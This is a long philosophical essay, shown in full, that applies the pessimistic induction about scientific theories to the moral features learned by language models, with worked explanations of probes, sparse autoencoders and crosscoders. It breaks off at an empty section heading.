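# Representational change across model scale and the pessimistic induction about learned moral concepts

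## The pessimistic induction, and what a learned feature is

The pessimistic induction is an argument in the philosophy of science that we should hesitate to treat a theory's success as good evidence that it is true. Many theories that predicted and explained a great deal later proved false, and scientists stopped believing in the things those theories described. A similar worry can arise about the neural networks behind language models such as ChatGPT. During training, these networks form internal features that help them predict text, and some of the features seem to correspond to moral notions such as harm. If smaller or earlier networks relied on features that larger or later ones don't use, the moral features in today's models may also be temporary, and may correspond to nothing outside the model.

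### Success, miracles and caloric

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least roughly right about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons and genes. Their best-known argument is the no-miracles argument, which Putnam (1975), in *What Is "Realism"?*, put as a challenge to positivists, who treat theories as devices for predicting observations. Physicists calculate with electrons and curved space-time, biologists reason about DNA molecules, and their predictions come out right. This would be astonishing luck if electrons and DNA molecules did not exist, but if they do, the natural explanation is that the theories are partly true accounts of how they behave. Putnam gave the argument its slogan in another text of the same year, where he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

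The argument also covers how theories replace each other. Newton's laws of gravitation are a limiting case of Einstein's, and they hold very nearly when speeds are low and gravity is weak. A realist can easily explain this by saying that Einstein gave a better account of the same thing Newton was describing. But Putnam asked what would happen if this pattern failed and each generation of scientists kept concluding that the last generation's entities had never existed. He wrote that a "meta-induction" would then become overwhelming: no theoretical term of fifty years ago referred to anything, so none of ours does either.

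A term refers when it picks out something in the world. "Phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, picks out nothing. "Electron" is a harder case. Nothing exactly fits the description that Niels Bohr gave of electrons early in the twentieth century, but there are particles with the right charge and mass, and their flow makes up the electric current in a wire. Putnam's Principle of Benefit of the Doubt tells us to assume that Bohr meant those particles. Putnam admitted that the principle has limits, since nobody would extend it far enough to make "phlogiston" refer.

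Larry Laudan replied that the record already looks about as bad as Putnam had feared. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, set a fairly generous standard of success: a theory counts as successful if it has worked well, with confirmed predictions and explanations across a range of cases. He then added a condition that realists find hard to refuse. A theory cannot be approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing; if there were nothing like genes, no genetic theory could be close to the truth, however well experiments had confirmed it. So he looked for theories that had been successful and whose central terms, by present lights, do not refer. He listed twelve, among them the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, and the vital forces of early physiology. For every successful theory that we still think refers, he supposed, one could find "half a dozen"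 that do not. (He introduced that ratio with "I daresay", and he had not counted.)

Laudan argues that the link also fails in the other direction. In his example, eighteenth-century chemists who believed in atoms were right that atoms exist, but their theory was so unsuccessful that most of their colleagues abandoned it.

Philosophers have argued more about caloric than about any other case on his list. Antoine Lavoisier, the eighteenth-century French chemist, took heat to be a substance and named it caloric. Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, describe his caloric as a weightless, elastic fluid that cannot be created or destroyed. Its particles repel one another and attract the particles of ordinary matter. These properties would explain why a body expands when heated, since the added caloric particles push apart, and why heat flows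 from warm bodies to cold ones until their temperatures are equal. When Joseph Black heated melting ice and found that its temperature did not change, he concluded that the caloric had combined with the water in a "latent" form that a thermometer cannot register. Votsis and Schurz think he made up that mechanism to fit the case, but physicists have kept the notion of latent heat.

The theory also had a success with numbers in it. For more than a century Newton's calculation of the speed of sound had come out almost 20 per cent too low. Finn (1964), in *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, follows Pierre-Simon Laplace's attempts to repair it. A sound wave squeezes the air as it passes. Laplace reasoned that squeezing releases caloric and warms the air, and that the wave moves too fast for this heat to leak away, so the pressure rises and the sound travels faster. In 1816 he wrote the correction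 as

speed of sound = Newton's value × √(C_p / C_v)

where C_p and C_v are the amounts of heat needed to warm a quantity of air by one degree at constant pressure and at constant volume. Laplace put the ratio at 1.5 and got 345.35 metres per second, against a measured 337.18. That is an error of about 2.4 per cent where Newton's had been close to 20, and the formula is still correct.

Finn's details make Laplace's success less impressive. The experiment behind the figure of 1.5 was faulty in just the way Laplace's theory required. Laplace's better result of 1823, 337.7 against a new measurement of 340.9, was by Finn's account "essentially independent of any theory of heat". So at least part of the agreement was luck, and part of it owed nothing to caloric. Pizzochero (2025) says in *Two Wrongs Make One Right* that realists and their opponents both tend to dismiss the possibility of such luck,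 and offers a purer example. Paul Drude's 1900 theory of metals gave roughly the right ratio between how well a metal conducts heat and how well it conducts electricity, because two large errors about electrons happened to cancel.

In 1824 Sadi Carnot also used caloric theory to reach many valid conclusions about the efficiency of heat engines, as Mendoza notes in *A Sketch for a History of Early Thermodynamics* (1961). Mendoza also gives the usual account of the theory's fall. Count Rumford bored cannon and Humphry Davy rubbed ice, and both found that mechanical work produces heat; James Joule later measured the rate of exchange. These findings were hard to reconcile with a fluid that cannot be created. By the middle of the nineteenth century physicists had adopted the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the energy of moving particles. Total energy is conserved, there is no heat fluid,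 and "caloric" refers to nothing. Psillos's *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat* (1994) defends the view that caloric theory's successful laws never depended on heat being a substance, while Chang's *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* defends the view that beliefs about the substance were central to them.

The ether is a cleaner case because it led to such an odd prediction. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave and that a wave needs something to travel in, so they filled space with a medium, the optical ether. They used it to explain reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory also implied that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, since light bending round the edge travels the same distance from every side and arrives there in step. Experimenters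 found the spot. "If that does not count as empirical success, nothing does!" Laudan wrote. He also reports that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Special relativity has no such medium. Laudan adds that some parts of the old theory, such as claims about the ether's density, therefore cannot survive as limiting cases of a theory that has no ether.

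The worry is older than Laudan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces it to a quarrel in 1890s Paris over the "bankruptcy of science". Philosophers disagree about what Laudan's list is supposed to prove. Many readers take him to be generalising from a sample: most successful theories so far were false, so present ones probably are too. That is a bold conclusion, and it ignores whatever new evidence present theories have. Others take him to argue that if false theories succeed this often, a theory's success alone does not justify believing it. This more modest reading implies nothing about which current theories will turn out to be false, but it already challenges the no-miracles argument, and it is the one to keep in mind for neural networks.

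### How a network comes to have features

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In training, a program gives the model a passage, checks what probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

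A language model learns features during training, without being given a list of concepts. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes internally and may use in computing its output. One example is the property of being in French. After "the cat drank the", a likely next word is "milk"; after "le chat a bu le", it is "lait". A model that cannot distinguish the two languages will assign too much probability to words from the wrong one, and so predict less accurately. Training therefore favours parameters that put the model in a different internal state when the text is French, at a point where later steps of the calculation can use the difference.

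The internal state is also a list of numbers. Each word has its own list, often several thousand entries long, and each successive layer of the network revises it. These numbers are the activations, and the pattern of activations for an input is the network's representation of it. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A researcher could run many French sentences and their English translations through the model and plot the resulting points. Calling the French feature a direction in this space means that the French points lie further along one particular line than the English points do, whatever the sentences are about.

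In symbols, the direction is a vector v of length one, the activations are a vector h, and the strength of the feature is the dot product h·v, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a toy network has three activations and v is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A French sentence with activations (2, 1, 5) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and its English translation, with activations (−1, 0.5, 5), scores −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. The third activation, which might have to do with cats, doesn't affect the score because the third entry of v is 0. There is no single "French number", since the feature lies across two of the three coordinates. In a real model it may lie across thousands. Most research on features assumes this picture, but a network could store a property in some more complicated way.

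One way to find such a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The researcher labels French and English sentences, records the model's activations on them, and fits a weight for each coordinate so that the weighted sum is high for French and low for English. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. If it classifies them well, the language of the text can be read from the activations. But the probe may have learned a correlate of French, such as accented letters, in which case it will misclassify Spanish as French. The activations can also contain information that the network never uses. To check whether the network uses it, the researcher has to intervene, for instance by subtracting the French direction from the activations and seeing whether the model starts to produce English words.

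A probe only finds what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a question. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The dictionary may have tens of thousands of entries d₁, d₂, … or more, and for any one input nearly all the strengths f are zero. Training penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing the activations badly, and commonly also for using too much total strength, which pushes it to use few entries at a time. This design assumes that a model has far more features than dimensions, but that only a handful of them matter for any given word. Someone then reads the passages on which an entry, say number 4,071, is strongest, sees that they are all in French, and names it "French", which is a guess. A larger dictionary may contain separate entries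 for French recipes and French news where a smaller one had a single entry, so what counts as one feature depends partly on the autoencoder used.

All this describes one network at one moment, but a history requires comparing several networks or moments. Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains, so a researcher can find the checkpoint where the French direction first appears and see whether it is still there in the last one. Researchers can also compare models across scale, meaning size in parameters and, with it, the data and computation used in training, or across generations, the successive releases of one developer. Generations usually differ in data and training method as well as size, which makes it hard to say what caused a change between them. Directions from models of different sizes can't be compared number by number, because a direction in a model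 with 2,048 activations per word is a list of 2,048 numbers, while one in a bigger model might be a list of 4,096. Researchers need an indirect method, such as a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one shared dictionary for two models.

### Learned moral concepts

In this argument, a learned moral concept is a feature of this same kind. "She pushed the boy on the swing" and "She pushed the boy off the swing" differ by one word, and only the second describes a harm. Given several hundred such pairs, a researcher can look for a direction along which the harmful sentence in each pair scores higher than the neutral one. If such a direction exists and also works on new sentences about new subjects, the model has an internal direction that separates descriptions of harm from matched neutral text.

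That finding is modest, because the direction might respond to unpleasantness in general or to violent vocabulary, much as the French probe might respond to accents. Even if it responds to harm, that is not the same as responding to wrongness. An avalanche harms people but does no wrong, and breaking a promise can be wrong even when nobody is hurt. Philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral facts for a feature to represent, whereas everyone agrees that some texts are in French.

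A model's stated moral opinions are different from its learned features. A chatbot asked whether it is wrong to break a promise will probably answer, but developers shape that answer with further training after the model has learned to predict text. A model without that further training might have a clear harm direction and still respond with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. A developer might also change a chatbot's verdict on promises without changing the underlying direction, and two models might give the same verdict through quite different internal computations. A survey of models' answers to moral questions is therefore poor evidence about which features they have kept.

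Lavoisier, Black and Laplace all did good work with the concept of caloric, a fluid that later scientists concluded had never existed. Does the history of features like the harm direction resemble that of caloric?

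## The argument carried over to neural networks

Nobody seems to have published a full pessimistic induction about the features of neural networks. But philosophers have published the realist argument it would have to answer, and most of the material for a reply exists, though it is scattered.

### The realist argument

Suppose ten companies each train a language model from scratch, and researchers find a direction for French in all ten. Each model gets worse at predicting French text when the researchers subtract that direction. The obvious explanation is that some text is in French and the models have learned to detect it. If no text were in French, it would be odd for the direction to improve predictions, and odder still for ten models to learn it separately.

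Realists about features generalise from cases like this. Learned features help networks predict, and similar features appear in different networks. They argue that the best explanation of both facts is that the features track real properties. A feature tracks a property if it helps the network predict because it responds to that property.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the part of this argument that starts from success. They say that a network does much the same job as a scientific theory, since it boils data down to something compact that yields predictions about new cases. Networks do this extraordinarily well in image recognition, the game of Go and computer programming. That would be a miracle, they argue, if what the networks encode did not roughly correspond to what is in their training data. The other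 part starts from recurrence, and Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, states the expectation behind it: if networks discover real patterns, networks of different designs should converge on the same ones. (They might also converge because they learn from similar data. The forum essay *An Ontology of Representations* puts the agreement down to the "statistical signature of the human-scale world".)

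One might object that training already explains the success, since it keeps whatever features lower the penalty. Bas van Fraassen, a critic of scientific realism, argued similarly that science is successful because only successful theories survive. This explains why we end up with useful features, but the realist wants to know what makes a particular feature useful.

A more serious difficulty is that a network might succeed at a task without having the concepts people use for it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) questions the inference that networks must have developed human concepts because they now perform tasks for which people use those concepts. It argues that a network may just be estimating probabilities, and concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. So even someone who accepts the realist argument for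 features in general still has to show that a particular feature is about harm.

### Two senses of "real"

Calling a feature real might mean that the network computes and uses it, or that it corresponds to something in the world. Suppose a developer trained a language model entirely on chemistry books from the 1780s. To predict those books well, the model would need a caloric feature that made words like "fluid" more likely in the right places. Researchers could find the feature and show that the model relied on it, and every other model trained on the same books would probably have one too. The feature would track a real pattern in how those chemists wrote, but it would not correspond to a real substance, because caloric does not exist.

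Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, draws much the same distinction. AI researchers often call a pattern of activations a representation because of what it does inside the network, whereas philosophers of science usually call a model a representation because of how it relates to the thing it models. Duede thinks writers on AI slide from the first usage to the second.

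The standard tests mostly concern what happens inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three of them from earlier work by Harding. Applied to the harm direction, they would go like this:

- **Information.** A probe can read from the activations whether a sentence describes a harm.
- **Use.** If researchers remove that information, the model does worse at tasks that depend on it.
- **Misrepresentation.** If researchers copy the relevant activations from "She pushed the boy off the swing" into the model's processing of "She pushed the boy on the swing", the model continues as though the boy had been hurt.

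The caloric feature could pass all three if the property were "this passage is about caloric". Kieval makes a related complaint in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, arguing that probes and copying activations can show that a network uses some piece of information, but need not give human inquirers a representation from which they can draw conclusions about the target. Kieval would have more confidence in a network whose designers had built knowledge of the subject into its structure, but designers of general-purpose language models don't build in a theory of ethics.

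Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a no-miracles argument to try to show that a network's representations correspond to things in the world. They argue that the representations must correspond to entities and laws "in the training data (and thus in the natural world)". That step from the training data to the natural world may be fair for a network trained on measurements of proteins. It fails for a network trained on text because, as the chemistry books show, text contains plenty of things that the natural world does not. They conclude that we should be realists about features "as variables of computation", which is a claim about the network rather than the world.

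Their second use of the argument is stronger. Suppose a researcher's account of a network correctly predicts the activations at every layer and what happens when someone changes them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that account were nothing like the network's real mechanism. This is a good reason to believe that a feature exists in the network, but it is no reason to believe that a harm feature tracks wrongness, or even harm, rather than the way people write about harm.

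Duede accepts that a trained network as a whole represents its target, but he sees no good evidence that its individual parts represent individual aspects of the target. He compares networks to lattice gas models, in which physicists simulate a fluid as points hopping around a flat grid in discrete time steps. The simulation gets the large-scale flow about right, but anyone who studied the grid to learn what water is made of would be badly misinformed. His argument is about units, layers and weights. A well-tested direction may be more likely to represent something, but the success of the whole network doesn't show that it does.

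*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) retreats further, arguing only for "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about anything. Its authors had earlier argued that predictive success is evidence that an AI system has representations. They find the weaker claim more plausible and think anti-realists can accept it. A pessimist could accept it too, since a feature that, like "caloric", refers to nothing might well be a quasi-representation.

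### The pessimistic reply

The pessimist's argument about moral features has four premises:

1. Earlier or smaller models had features that succeeded, in that they helped those models predict.
2. Later or larger models dropped many of those features or restructured them. (A model restructures a feature when it keeps the feature but changes its boundaries, its relations to other features or its role in the computation.)
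3. The dropped features tracked nothing real.
4. The moral features of present models are relevantly like the dropped ones.

If all four hold, present moral features probably track nothing real either.

Evidence for the first premise has to come from the older model while it still had the feature. That evidence has to show both that the feature carried the relevant information and that the model used the feature.

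Supporting the second premise requires a way to match features across models or checkpoints. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this for two small open models from the Pythia series. They trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven points in each model's training and matched features that were active on the same text. Features appeared and disappeared about forty times faster in the first 1 per cent of training than afterwards.

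The timing of this turnover weakens the first premise, even though the turnover itself seems to support the pessimist. It was fastest while the smaller model still predicted poorly. At the end of that early period, the model's average penalty was still above 5, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability below 0.7 per cent. By the end of training the penalty was about 2.9, or roughly 5.5 per cent. Laudan's list worries realists because the theories on it worked, so the pessimist needs features that a model lost *after* they had become useful.

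Turnover matters to the realist even if we don't yet know what the lost features tracked. *The probabilistic no miracles argument* (Sprenger, 2015) shows that the force of the no-miracles argument depends on how stable theories are in the discipline. If the same holds for features, then the more often useful features are lost, the weaker the inference from success to tracking.

The third premise is the hardest to support. It requires a standard for what is real, preferably one independent of both models, and an explanation of how a feature could help with prediction while tracking nothing. A helpful feature usually responds to something in the text, even if only to accented letters, so the pessimist may have to claim only that the dropped features did not track the properties researchers had named them after. This weaker claim would still be a serious problem for moral features.

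To support the fourth premise, the pessimist has to say which similarities matter. Stecher and colleagues sorted the features present after the first thousand training steps by how widely their activity was spread over the text. In the smaller model, 43 per cent of the most widely spread quarter survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6 per cent of the least widely spread quarter. If moral features resemble the first group, the losses in the second are weak evidence about them. Projecting any such rate from past models to future ones also raises statistical problems.

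### Two conclusions

The argument's conclusion, as stated, is that present moral features track no moral property. This is different from concluding that later models will restructure those features. The two are easy to confuse because, in the history of science, people often abandoned a theory when they discovered it was false. But a later model can restructure a feature that did track a moral property, or keep one that did not.

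A feature could persist in every new model without tracking a moral property. New models trained on those chemistry books would all keep the caloric feature, and new models trained on a society's writings might all keep a feature for what that society *calls* wrong. A feature could also change considerably and still track the same property, just as "electron" kept its reference on Putnam's view. A harm feature that used to miss insults and now includes them may have become better at tracking harm.

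The prediction of restructuring doesn't depend on the third premise, because restructuring could occur whether or not the old features tracked anything. It can also be tested directly. A researcher could find the harm direction in a current model, record its scores for a fixed set of passages about avalanches, surgery, insults and broken promises, and announce in advance how much disagreement should count as restructuring. The researcher would then repeat the measurements on the developer's next model. The main obstacle is access, because the test requires the activations of both models and many developers don't release them.

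No similar test exists for the claim that present features track no moral property. It would require an agreed list of moral facts to compare the scores with. Philosophers have no such list, and having one would make the argument largely unnecessary.

### Trusting today's models to convict yesterday's

Physicists say there is no caloric because they believe the kinetic theory of heat. But if success is poor evidence of truth, the kinetic theory's success gives us little reason to believe it, and without that belief it is unclear why caloric should count as a failure. The pessimist therefore seems to rely on the same confidence in present science that the argument is meant to undermine.

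The same objection applies to features. Suppose a newer model's harm feature scores many sentences differently from an old model's, and a researcher concludes that the old feature did not track harm. The researcher is assuming that the newer feature is right.

The usual reply is that the pessimist doesn't have to trust the newer model, because the argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which adopts the opponent's assumption and shows that it leads to a contradiction. The realist assumes that successful features track the properties they appear to track. The newer harm feature is successful, so it tracks harm. The older one disagrees with it about many sentences, so the older one did not track harm. But the older one was successful too, so by the same assumption it did. The pessimist resolves the contradiction by rejecting the assumption.

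This is a fair reply, but it limits what the argument can show. A reductio of this kind shows only that success doesn't guarantee tracking, and it takes many such cases to show that success is poor evidence of it. Even then, today's harm feature might track harm perfectly, but we would need some reason other than its success to think so.

The reductio also requires the old and new representations to conflict. Heat can't be both an indestructible fluid and the motion of particles, so one of the two theories has to be wrong. But suppose a small model has one feature for dogs, and a larger model has separate features for poodles, spaniels and so on. Nothing in the larger model implies that there are no dogs. Or suppose the old harm feature responds to any injury, and the new one only to injuries that somebody inflicted. Both properties are real. The features conflict only because a researcher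 labelled both of them "harm", and a realist can remove the conflict by relabelling the old one "injury". Too much relabelling would make realism empty, just as a generous enough reading could make even "phlogiston" refer to something. A realist who relabels a feature should at least be able to predict from the new label which sentences the feature will respond to, and then check.

We can check what many features tracked without a reductio. For example, someone who reads French can tell us whether a feature tracked French, so we don't have to trust any model. Moral features are the hardest to check because people disagree about the labels.

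### Where the comparison with science strains

Einstein knew Newton's theory, and his own had to account for its successes. A new language model usually starts from random parameters, without access to the previous model's features, so it is a little misleading to say that it "dropped" one of them. (Checkpoints from a single training run are different, because each develops from the last.) Because habit and tradition can't carry a feature into a separately trained model, its recurrence there is better evidence than the survival of an idea among scientists who all read the same textbooks. A feature that fails to recur hasn't been considered and rejected, and it may be missing only because the new model started from different random parameters.

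Evidence also can't count against a feature the way Joule's measurements could count against caloric theory, because a feature, unlike a theory, makes no claims. A feature can fade during training because another feature does the same job more efficiently, or because the space is more useful for something else. Neither would show that the feature had tracked nothing.

Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, argue that this is true of machine learning as a whole. They say it produces "naked predictions", numbers without any account of what exists, and is "not so much unfalsifiable as self-correcting". They imagine Newton applying machine learning to the movements of the planets. In the machine's internal states he might have found hundreds of pages of numerical relationships that no human could use, but probably not the inverse square law. They also claim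 that only the first and last layers of a neural network can be interpreted. Probes and sparse autoencoders have since made that look too strong, but being able to interpret a feature does not make the feature a claim about anything.

Researchers can refute the label they give a feature. "Caloric" came with its own description, but the name "French" for feature number 4,071 is only a researcher's guess, and the network is unchanged if that guess is wrong. A history of discarded labels would closely resemble Laudan's list, but it would be a history of interpretability research, and would give us reason to doubt researchers' present labels rather than the networks' features.

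Both the pessimist and the realist can run experiments on networks that they can't run on the history of science. Philosophers still argue about whether Laplace needed caloric to correct the speed of sound, and nobody can repeat that history without caloric to find out. With a network, a researcher can delete a feature from an old checkpoint and measure how much worse the predictions become. This doesn't quite show whether the model needed the feature, because the rest of the network developed alongside it and may depend on it in ways that another network would not. To find that out, someone would have to train the model again while preventing the feature from forming.

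## What counts as keeping, changing or abandoning a feature

Suppose a researcher has found a French feature in an older model and wants to know what became of it in a newer one. There are at least five possible answers:

- Persistence. The newer model has a direction that separates French text from other text, and it predicts French less well when somebody removes that direction, just as the older model did.
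- Relocation. The newer model has the feature and uses it for the same purpose, but different components compute it. The older model might compute it in its third layer and the newer one in its tenth.
- Restructuring. The newer model has a related feature, or several, with different boundaries. It might split French into Parisian and Québécois, merge it with Spanish and Italian, or redraw it so that "sauté" in an English recipe no longer counts.
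- Disuse. A probe can still read from the newer model's activations whether a passage is French, but removing that information no longer affects the model's predictions.
- Loss. A simple probe can't read it from the activations any more.

The last definition specifies a simple probe because a large enough one could learn French vocabulary on its own and use it to identify French passages from any activations that still preserved the words. Loss means the newer model no longer represents the property in an easily readable form.

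The loss of a feature is the strongest evidence for the pessimistic induction, and restructuring can count as evidence too. Relocation can't, because the same feature still does the same job. Disuse, where a feature can still be recovered from the model but the model no longer uses it, is closer to abandonment than it seems. Chemists now hold that a burning metal takes up oxygen instead of giving off phlogiston. They don't use the amount of phlogiston the metal supposedly lost, although anyone could still calculate it from their records of how much oxygen the metal gained.

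### How a crosscoder compares two models

Separately trained sparse autoencoders number their features independently, so feature 4,071 in one has no particular relation to feature 4,071 in another. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed the crosscoder to solve this problem with a single shared dictionary. They described their paper, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, as a preliminary note.

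A researcher runs the same passage through both models and records the activations at a chosen layer, h_A from the older model and h_B from the newer one. For each feature i, the crosscoder computes a single strength from both lists:

f_i = ReLU(p_i·h_A + q_i·h_B + c_i)

Here p_i and q_i are lists of learned weights, c_i is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the three terms are 1.5, 0.9 and −0.4, the strength is 2.0. If their sum is negative, the feature is off. This step, the joint encoding, gives each feature only one strength, so a feature is on or off for both models together.

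The crosscoder then tries to rebuild each model's activations from the same strengths, using separate directions for the two models:

h_A ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + f₃a₃ + …

h_B ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + f₃b₃ + …

These sums, each of which also has a learned constant, are the separate decoders. The French feature might point along a₁ in the older model and along a different direction, b₁, in the newer one. It counts as one feature because it responds to the same text in both. A crosscoder will therefore treat a feature as persistent even if its direction differs between the models, as long as both have computed it by the layer under study.

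Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the following loss, where ĥ_A and ĥ_B are the rebuilt activations and the double bars mean the length of a vector:

loss = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ × Σ f_i(‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖)

As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the squared terms penalise reconstruction error and the last term is the sparsity penalty. The constant λ sets the strength of that penalty.

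Because the two lengths are added together, a feature with a direction of length 1 in each model incurs a penalty of 2 for every unit of strength, the same total as two features that each belong to one model. If the penalty used the square root of the summed squares instead, the shared feature would incur only about 1.41, and training would favor shared features wherever possible. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to find features that only one model has, so they chose the sum, which doesn't lower the penalty for sharing.

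### Measuring presence and use

The lengths give a measure of where a feature is present, the relative decoder norm:

relative decoder norm = ‖b_i‖ / (‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖)

A feature can be classified by dividing its vector length in the newer model by the sum of its vector lengths in both models. The result is near 0 for a feature found only in the older model, near 0.5 for a shared one and near 1 for a feature found only in the newer model. For example, a feature with length 0.2 in the older model and 1.8 in the newer model scores 0.9.

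Lindsey and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, using a dictionary of a million features, and found that the features fell into three clear groups. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own, and nearly all the rest were shared. Most shared features had the same direction in both models, but a few thousand had directions that were barely related or even opposed. The researchers suspected that in these cases Claude 3 Sonnet was using an old concept in a new way, which would count as restructuring, but they hadn't investigated this.

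A long decoder direction doesn't show that a model uses the feature. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, wanted to know when features start and stop mattering to a task, so they measured what happens when a feature is missing. One of their tasks is making a verb agree with its subject. After "The keys to the cabinet", the right verb is "are" and the wrong one is "is". They define

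m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

and the indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the value of m with the feature's strength set to zero, minus the value of m without interference. A positive effect means that deleting the feature makes the mistake more likely. (In practice they estimate these effects with a method based on gradients, which is much quicker than deleting thousands of features one at a time.) For three checkpoints, the relative indirect effect is a list of three shares:

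relative indirect effect = (|IE₁|, |IE₂|, |IE₃|) / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

For example, a hypothetical feature might have absolute effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at three successive checkpoints. These add up to 1, so the shares are also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the effects are all positive and the intact model gives "are" nine times the probability of "is" at every checkpoint. The effects are differences between logarithms, so deleting the feature at the first checkpoint divides that ratio by e^0.6, or about 1.8, and leaves about five to one. Deleting it at the last checkpoint leaves about eight to one, so the feature has come to matter less on this task.

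We couldn't learn much from the shares alone. Effects of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 give the same shares, although deleting that feature would hardly change anything at any checkpoint. Effects of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 also give the same shares, although the feature was making the right verb *less* likely at the middle checkpoint. A low share needn't mean a low effect. If the effects were 0.6, 2.4 and 3.0, the first checkpoint's share would be only 0.1, although its effect would still be 0.6. The shares also depend on which checkpoints are included. If we left the first one out of the original example, the other two would have shares of 0.75 and 0.25.

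The shares also don't show that the feature is disappearing. It may be as easy to read from the activations as before, but a second feature now does the same job, so deleting either one alone does little harm. A researcher would have to delete both to test this. The model may also still depend on the feature for something else, such as choosing between "it" and "they".

A probe has the opposite weakness, because it can hide change. One trained on the last checkpoint might classify 99 per cent of sentences correctly, but that score is compatible with persistence, relocation or disuse. Probes can also create the false appearance of turnover. A researcher has to fit a new probe for each model, and if only one of the probes relies on accented letters, the two will classify Spanish sentences differently even if the models represent French identically. A model might also start storing a property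 in a form that no single direction captures, in which case a probe that relies on a single direction will fail and the property will seem to be lost.

### Shared features that look exclusive

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways the crosscoder's sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look as if it belongs to only one model.

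Complete shrinkage can make a feature that has only grown stronger look new. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and the sparsity weight λ is 1. In the newer model, the feature's true direction has length 2, so keeping it adds a penalty of 2, while dropping it would add a squared error of 4. In the older model, its true direction has length 0.1, so keeping it adds 0.1, while dropping it adds only 0.01. The crosscoder therefore reduces its loss by setting the older model's direction to zero, which gives the feature a relative decoder norm of 1, as if it existed only in the newer model.

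The other is latent decoupling, where a "latent" is a dictionary entry. The crosscoder represents the feature with one entry for the newer model and other entries for the older one. Training doesn't reward sharing, so the penalty for this can be no higher than for a single shared entry. Minder and colleagues found pairs of entries, one exclusive to each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction. Anyone counting entries would record one feature lost and another gained, even though a single feature had persisted.

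To measure how common these errors are, the researchers took each feature that seemed exclusive to the newer model and found the scale at which it best explained the older model's activations. They then divided that scale by the best scale for the newer model. The ratio is close to 0 for a truly exclusive feature and close to 1 for one that is equally present in both models. They ran this test on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The standard crosscoder had found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, and most failed the test.

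Their remedy is to stop penalising length and use a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features in each batch of text and turns the rest off. Most of the exclusive features it found passed the same test. They also seemed to matter to the chat model's predictions. The researchers added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the real chat model. Near the start of a response, the half of the features that looked most exclusive closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the standard crosscoder, the features that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest.

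Even the improved version can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started responding to different text, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious gap, because changes in what a feature responds to are among the main things a history of moral features would need to detect. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues showed how the confusion could arise. They generated artificial activations for two models that drew on the same pool of features but did not always use them on the same inputs. The crosscoder treated features that the models rarely used on the same inputs as exclusive to each model. So if a harm feature narrowed from all injuries to only those that someone inflicted, a crosscoder might show the change as one feature lost and another gained.

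Crosscoders can also hide turnover. In the real models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. The likely reason is that the dictionary has too few entries for every feature. A shared feature is penalized in two models but also improves two reconstructions, so an exclusive feature has to be active very often to get an entry. A rare feature that one model had lost might therefore get none. Reserving about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 entries for shared features, with a much lower penalty, left the remaining exclusive features easier to interpret.

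A shared decoder can be misleading too. *fmxcoders* reports that when a crosscoder covers several layers of one model, a typical feature's decoder norms are spread evenly over the layers, even though only one or two layers determine when the feature is active. If the same thing happens between models, a feature could have a relative decoder norm of 0.5 even though only one model determines when it is active.

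### Different dictionaries of one model

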